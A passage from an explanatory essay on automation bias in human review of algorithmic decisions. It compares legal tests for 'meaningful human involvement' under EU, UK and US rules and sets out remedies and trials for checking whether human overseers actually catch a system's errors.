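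*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, a 2025 review by Chiara Natali and colleagues, treats the loss of existing skills and the failure to gain new ones as separate dangers. The two need different remedies, because an experienced doctor may need only regular practice, while a trainee first has to learn the skill without AI.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends which case or action an official should deal with next, including in cases where the government wants to remove someone from the country. Privacy International obtained documents about it under freedom of information law, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. An official who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons. An official who accepted it clicked a button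 and confirmed that other records were up to date, but did not have to explain anything. Campaigners feared that officials would rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations because accepting them was so much easier.

The department replied that the tool is not AI because it follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. This makes little difference to the campaigners' objection, since officials can defer to a fixed rule as easily as to a trained model. The department also said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and must weigh each case on its merits, but that does not explain why disagreeing with a recommendation should take more work than accepting it.

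Asking reviewers to explain their rejections is sensible because the agency learns where the tool goes wrong. But each explanation takes time the reviewer could use to look for other mistakes. Suppose a caseworker has 600 minutes for 100 cases, and each written rejection takes ten minutes. If she rejects 20 recommendations, she spends 200 minutes writing and has four minutes left to read each case. A colleague who accepts every recommendation has six.

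The Home Office documents do not show how often officials disagreed, but figures exist for a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed the computer's choice in only 0.58 per cent of cases, though the rules allowed them to. Short interviews and a fear that superiors would question the change seem to have discouraged them. It would be surprising if a short questionnaire had placed more than 99 in 100 people correctly, so the low rate probably reflects some deference, although it does not prove it.

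### Comparing the remedies

**A cap on caseload** is the only remedy that directly gives reviewers more time. With a minimum of 20 minutes a case, the ten reviewers can handle 300 of the 1,000 cases, so the agency must hire more people, let cases wait or raise the threshold so that the system flags fewer cases and misses more. A military command would have to strike fewer targets. A cap doesn't ensure that reviewers use the extra time well, so it achieves little if they no longer know what to look for.

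**Practice without the tool** addresses that problem but takes time from other work. If a reviewer with 600 minutes decides ten of her 100 cases unaided at 20 minutes each, she has less than four and a half minutes for each of the others. The people in those ten cases also miss any benefit the tool brings. Practising on archived cases with known answers avoids this second drawback and lets reviewers find out when they were wrong.

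Such feedback is often missing in the most serious cases. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved. An American official replied that the independent investigation replaced that review. Either way, officers who were still choosing targets could not study what had gone wrong. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes a mandatory pause, independent audit and public account after grave harm to civilians. Unlike forced pauses for a single reviewer, this would give a whole command time to learn.

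**Making agreement and disagreement take equal effort** is probably the cheapest remedy. The Home Office could ask for reasons in 20 of every 100 cases, picked at random after the caseworker has decided. This would take the same 200 minutes however often she disagreed, and because any case might be picked, she would have a reason to think about all of them. The department would see fewer explanations of rejected recommendations, so it would learn more slowly where the tool fails. It could partly make up for this by studying the rejections itself.

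Staff who override the AI most need protection where managers track overrides. If a supervisor hears about every override that turns out badly but never about the AI errors that staff let through, agreeing with the AI is the safe choice for anyone who wants a promotion. Managers should therefore examine both bad overrides and missed errors, and judge an override by what the reviewer could have known at the time.

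The last two remedies need a limit, because the commanders who bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike were also overriding a machine. A rule that made an alert about old intelligence as easy to dismiss as to accept would have helped them do so. Where one outcome is far worse than the other, an agency could require extra work to choose that outcome, rather than to disagree with the system. An officer would then have to give reasons for bombing a building or removing someone from the country, whether or not the system had recommended it, but could decide against it with a click.

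## What the law counts as human involvement

Most laws in this area depend on whether a person was involved in the decision. Few specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how easy it must be to disagree with the machine. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a London public-sector body and a law firm, explains that human review can determine whether the strict rules on automated decisions apply at all, and can also be a legal duty in its own right. An agency may therefore rely on the same officer to avoid the strict rules under one law and to comply with another.

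### Two hundred files in a day

Suppose a benefit office has software that scores claims for likely fraud and recommends stopping payment on any claim that scores above a threshold. One officer approves all 200 recommendations she receives in an eight-hour day, which leaves an average of 2.4 minutes for each file.

This record does not prove that the officer failed to read the files, because the software may have been right every time. If each recommendation has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 200 are correct is 13 per cent. At a 5 per cent error rate, it is about one in 28,500. Judging the officer by the totals therefore requires knowing the software's error rate, which the office may never have measured.

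### "Solely" automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". This right covers decisions with legal effects, such as refusing a social benefit, and decisions that affect a person about as seriously. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing.

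In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities say that a person's involvement should be more than a token review, and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let the office escape Article 22 by having someone click a button. If the benefit officer merely clicked through the files, the 200 decisions probably still count as solely automated under Article 22.

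Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. A parliament could therefore let a benefits office stop payments without any human review, as long as the law also protected claimants' rights. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses health data, as many decisions about disability benefits would.

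Regulators enforce the article. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes a penalty announced in October 2026. The Dutch authority found that Uber had automatically blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which cost them their income from the app. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed.

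The case is easy when a company has no reviewer. The benefit office is closer to an earlier dispute over Uber's dismissals of drivers. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that human involvement in some of those dismissals was little more than symbolic. Courts can therefore look past a reviewer's formal role, but somebody has to bring the case and obtain evidence of how the reviewer worked.

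In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 that would, among other things, let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that national governments agreed their position on the wider package, which includes this proposal, in October 2026 and that the European Parliament should follow in February 2027. The governments and Parliament can start negotiating only then, so the existing wording still applied in December 2026.

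### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended Article 22 to an earlier stage of the process in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

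The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision when another party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Court reasoned, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that companies could circumvent Article 22 of the GDPR if the law treated the score as mere preparation, and that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

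The ruling shifts legal attention from the person who signs the decision to whoever produced the information behind it. A credit agency now needs one of Article 22's exceptions for its scoring and must give people meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that this explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the authority or court and can no longer just refuse to answer, as SCHUFA did.

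If a contractor scores the 200 benefit claims, a court might hold that the contractor's scoring was the decision. Approving every recommendation is good evidence that the officer drew strongly on the scores. But the CJEU set no percentage for "strongly", and its ruling concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend it to public benefits. If the office calculates the scores itself, it has the information that the claimant needs, and the main question is again whether the officer's review was only a token.

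The ruling on credit scores fits other kinds of machine-selected information less well. In the allowance office, the software left out the doctor's letter but calculated no probability about the applicant. One could argue that this selection determined the refusal as surely as a low score would have, but the ruling does not settle the question. It also leaves open the case of a summary that omits a fact in the claimant's favour.

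### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

Under the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a token review by a person is not enough. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

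The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains the term in draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
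- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- weigh the relevant data behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, because designers work long before anyone makes a decision about a particular claimant.

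The benefit officer may well have the authority and training, but 2.4 minutes may not be enough to assess a file and consider the relevant data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) covers an older statement by the regulator that fits this case closely. The regulator said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they really assessed its output.

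However, failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than under the EU's rules. The office may still make the decisions if it tells claimants about the decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main exception is for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These require explicit consent or a legal basis involving substantial public interest.

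This gives the office an odd incentive to maintain that the officer's clicks are meaningful, because it can then argue that it owes claimants none of these safeguards. If it admits that its decisions are automated, each claimant can ask for a person to intervene. LOTI and Shoosmiths point out that public bodies often have duties of review and transparency under other laws, so claimants may still have some safeguards. Still, a poor review that is accepted as meaningful could leave them worse off than no review.

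The draft also does not account for errors or omissions in information that a machine has gathered. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. That seems right if the clock is accurate, but a manager who sees only the clock's records cannot discover that it was running fast. The criterion about relevant data concerns the data behind the decision, so an office could meet it even if the software had already removed the crucial document from the file.

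Ministers can override much of this by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that state whether certain kinds of cases count as having meaningful human involvement. The guidance is not final either. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

The Act's test for the intelligence services is much weaker. For them, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an intelligence officer approved 200 recommendations without opening a file, those decisions would not count as entirely automated, because the officer could have rejected each one.

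### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act usually treats human review as a requirement, not as grounds for exemption. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether people receive or keep public benefits. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory work, but not if they profile people, as the fraud software does.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The deployer, in this case the benefit office, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

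None of this applied to the office yet in December 2026. The high-risk rules had been due to start in August, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them days before. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as fraud software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay also covers the two-person rule for face matches, because that rule is part of Article 14.

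Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find nothing in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers named only this bias and not, for example, a tendency to distrust good advice.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where workload and management can encourage it. In the test case, a software company could display a warning about the bias on every screen and send the office a training video, and the office could still give its officer 200 files a day. The office might fall short of its own duty to arrange competent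 oversight, but the company could say it had complied with the awareness rule.

Awareness is also a modest aim, since a general warning about AI errors gave people only partial protection in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that an officer deferred too much to a system, a regulator usually needs to know what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards written to help companies apply the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and should hold both providers and deployers accountable. They also ask whether the law should regulate automation bias as a risk in itself. Currently, whether a system tends to encourage automation bias does not affect whether the Act classes it as high-risk.

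### "Principal basis" in American government

In the United States, the closest equivalent is Memorandum M-25-21, an instruction that the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025. It is not a statute and does not bind the states, which run many benefit programmes. It applies extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to Froude, the safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

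If the benefit office were a federal agency, it could argue that the officer's judgement was the principal basis for each decision and that the software's output was only advisory. If that argument succeeded, the safeguards would not apply, including the training that might have made the officer's judgement useful.

The Department of Homeland Security has made a similar argument. Its latest list of AI systems includes several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact because they can affect people's rights. Froude reports that the department classed these tools, including the border towers, as not high-impact because it did not fully rely on their output and a person always reviewed it before anyone acted. She also discusses ELITE, a Palantir app that immigration officers use to map "potential deportation targets" in an area.

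The department's reasoning, as Froude reports it, does not match the memorandum's wording. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so an AI output can be one even if the officer also relies on other things. If officers use a map of targets to choose which neighbourhood to visit, the map is surely a principal basis for going there, even if they use their own judgement when they arrive.

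But Froude's own argument goes too far in the other direction. She reasons that people cannot forget an output once they have seen it, so it becomes part of the basis for whatever they do next. That may be true, but it does not necessarily make the output a principal basis. A caseworker who reads a score and then spends an hour with the claimant's records may rely mainly on the records. A better test would compare what officers decide with and without the output. If the benefit officer stops payment on all 200 flagged claims but would have stopped it on only 20 without seeing a score, the score is a principal basis for the decisions.

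### California's rules for businesses

California has the most detailed American definition. Its privacy regulator completed rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and the main duties start on 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

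The rules apply to businesses, so they do not cover a public benefit office. If the same officer worked for a private lender and approved 200 automated loan refusals, the lender would probably fail this test because the officer hardly analysed anything. The lender would then have to tell applicants about the technology, explain how it worked in their case, and let them either opt out or appeal to a person who could overturn the decision.

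An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which resembled the American federal test. The regulator dropped that wording, so a lender whose staff properly review each refusal is outside the rules, even if the score largely determines their decisions.

### The same officer under each rule

The table assumes that the officer clicked through the 200 files without really assessing them.

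| Rule | Wording that matters | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | In force | Triggered; lawful only under an exception, such as a national law |
| UK Act, general rule | "no meaningful human involvement" | In force since February 2026 | Triggered; usually lawful if claimants get the safeguards |
| UK Act, intelligence services | No human "opportunity" to influence the decision | Enacted in 2025 | Avoided, if an intelligence service made them |
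| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can effectively oversee the system | Applies from December 2027 | Not yet triggered; later, good design and training might satisfy much of it |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | "a principal basis" | In force | Avoided, if a federal agency persuades itself that the officer decides |
| California's rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Duties start in January 2027 | Not triggered by a public office; triggered by a lender |

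If the officer had read every file carefully and agreed each time, the office would not trigger Article 22 or the general British rule. But the office would have the same 200 approvals in either case. Records of how long each file was open and what else the officer looked at would help to distinguish the two cases. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently, so a regulator cannot assume that a policy describes what staff do.

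### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, whose 2021 paper on government algorithms appeared near the start, thinks that rules like these can do harm even when agencies obey them. He examined 41 policies and found three common approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machines, stressing that officials keep their discretion, and requiring human input to be meaningful. His argument has four steps:

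1. All three approaches assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
3. Requiring oversight therefore gives governments a reason to adopt flawed tools without making those tools safe, and lets agencies and suppliers shift blame to front-line staff.
4. Governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard until somebody has shown that it works.

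Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and give evidence that its planned oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved this justification. The benefit office could not start using its fraud software just by promising that an officer would look at every file.

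The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), supports much of this diagnosis. It lists common assumptions about oversight that often turn out to be wrong, including that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it and that oversight can make up for a poor system.

One of its examples, Australia's Robodebt scheme, resembles the case of the officer with 200 files. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check. Management targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. Staff could in theory override the system, so a law that required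 only this power would not have protected the recipients.

The EDPS draws a milder conclusion than Green. It treats oversight as one safeguard among several and wants organisations to improve it. When reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it proposes a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation treats the system as if it were acting alone. This would stop the benefit office from using its officer as evidence that its software needs no other safeguards. But the EDPS says its guidance does not interpret the law, so the presumption does not change how Article 22 applies.

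The second step of Green's argument is too broad. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, for example, caught many scores that were too low. Evidence that oversight often fails is a good reason to test it in each setting, but not to assume it will fail in all of them.

Green's burden of proof may also protect an older process that nobody has tested either. Suppose caseworkers wrongly stop 8 per cent of the claims they investigate without software, and would wrongly stop 6 per cent with it. If the office cannot afford to prove this, claimants are left with the worse process. Green can answer that a faulty algorithm repeats its mistakes across thousands of claims before anyone notices, so it should have to meet a higher standard of proof. That answer is strong for a system that stops people's income, but weaker for software that sorts the post.

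His objection about legitimacy is harder to answer. In the department's list of AI systems, an agency cites human review as its reason for not applying other safeguards, but it publishes no evidence of how often reviewers disagree with the tools or whether they are right when they do. Training the reviewers better would not solve this, because the exemption depends on their presence and not on how well they perform.

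### Testing the overseers

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, suggested putting Green's demand for evidence into the Act. Companies must already assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The article proposed adding randomised trials to that assessment, to test whether people can use the system's good advice and reject its bad advice. If human oversight could not prevent the system's biases, nobody would be allowed to deploy it in that form. Lawmakers did not add such a requirement to Article 14.

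The article also mentions an experiment in which people did not learn, over several rounds, to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Experience on the job may therefore not correct the problem, which is a reason to test people before relying on them.

A small trial would be enough for the benefit office. It could place archived claims with known mistakes among the current files and randomly assign officers either 40 files a day, which allows 12 minutes for each, or 200. If officers with 200 files catch 20 per cent of the planted mistakes and those with 40 catch 40 per cent, about 80 planted mistakes in each group would give the office roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The office would need to spread the mistakes over many officers so that one unusually careful person did not decide the result. It should also plant claims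 that the software got right, to see how often officers wrongly overrule it.

The office could test the officer in the example too. If it planted mistakes in 30 of the files and the officer approved all 30, the office could be about 95 per cent confident that this officer catches no more than one mistake in ten. That would give a regulator much better evidence than the fact that the officer changed nothing. The test would also avoid the problem that Laux and Ruschemeier raise about proof, because the office would know the right answer for every planted file.

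Who runs the trial matters as much as how many files it includes. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the AI Act lets the provider assess its own system, so a company would test whether its own product is easy to supervise. It would probably use rested volunteers who expected mistakes. The workload of 200 files a day comes from the benefit office, and no trial at the software company would reveal it. The office would therefore have to run its own test, and repeat it whenever it changed the software or the caseload.
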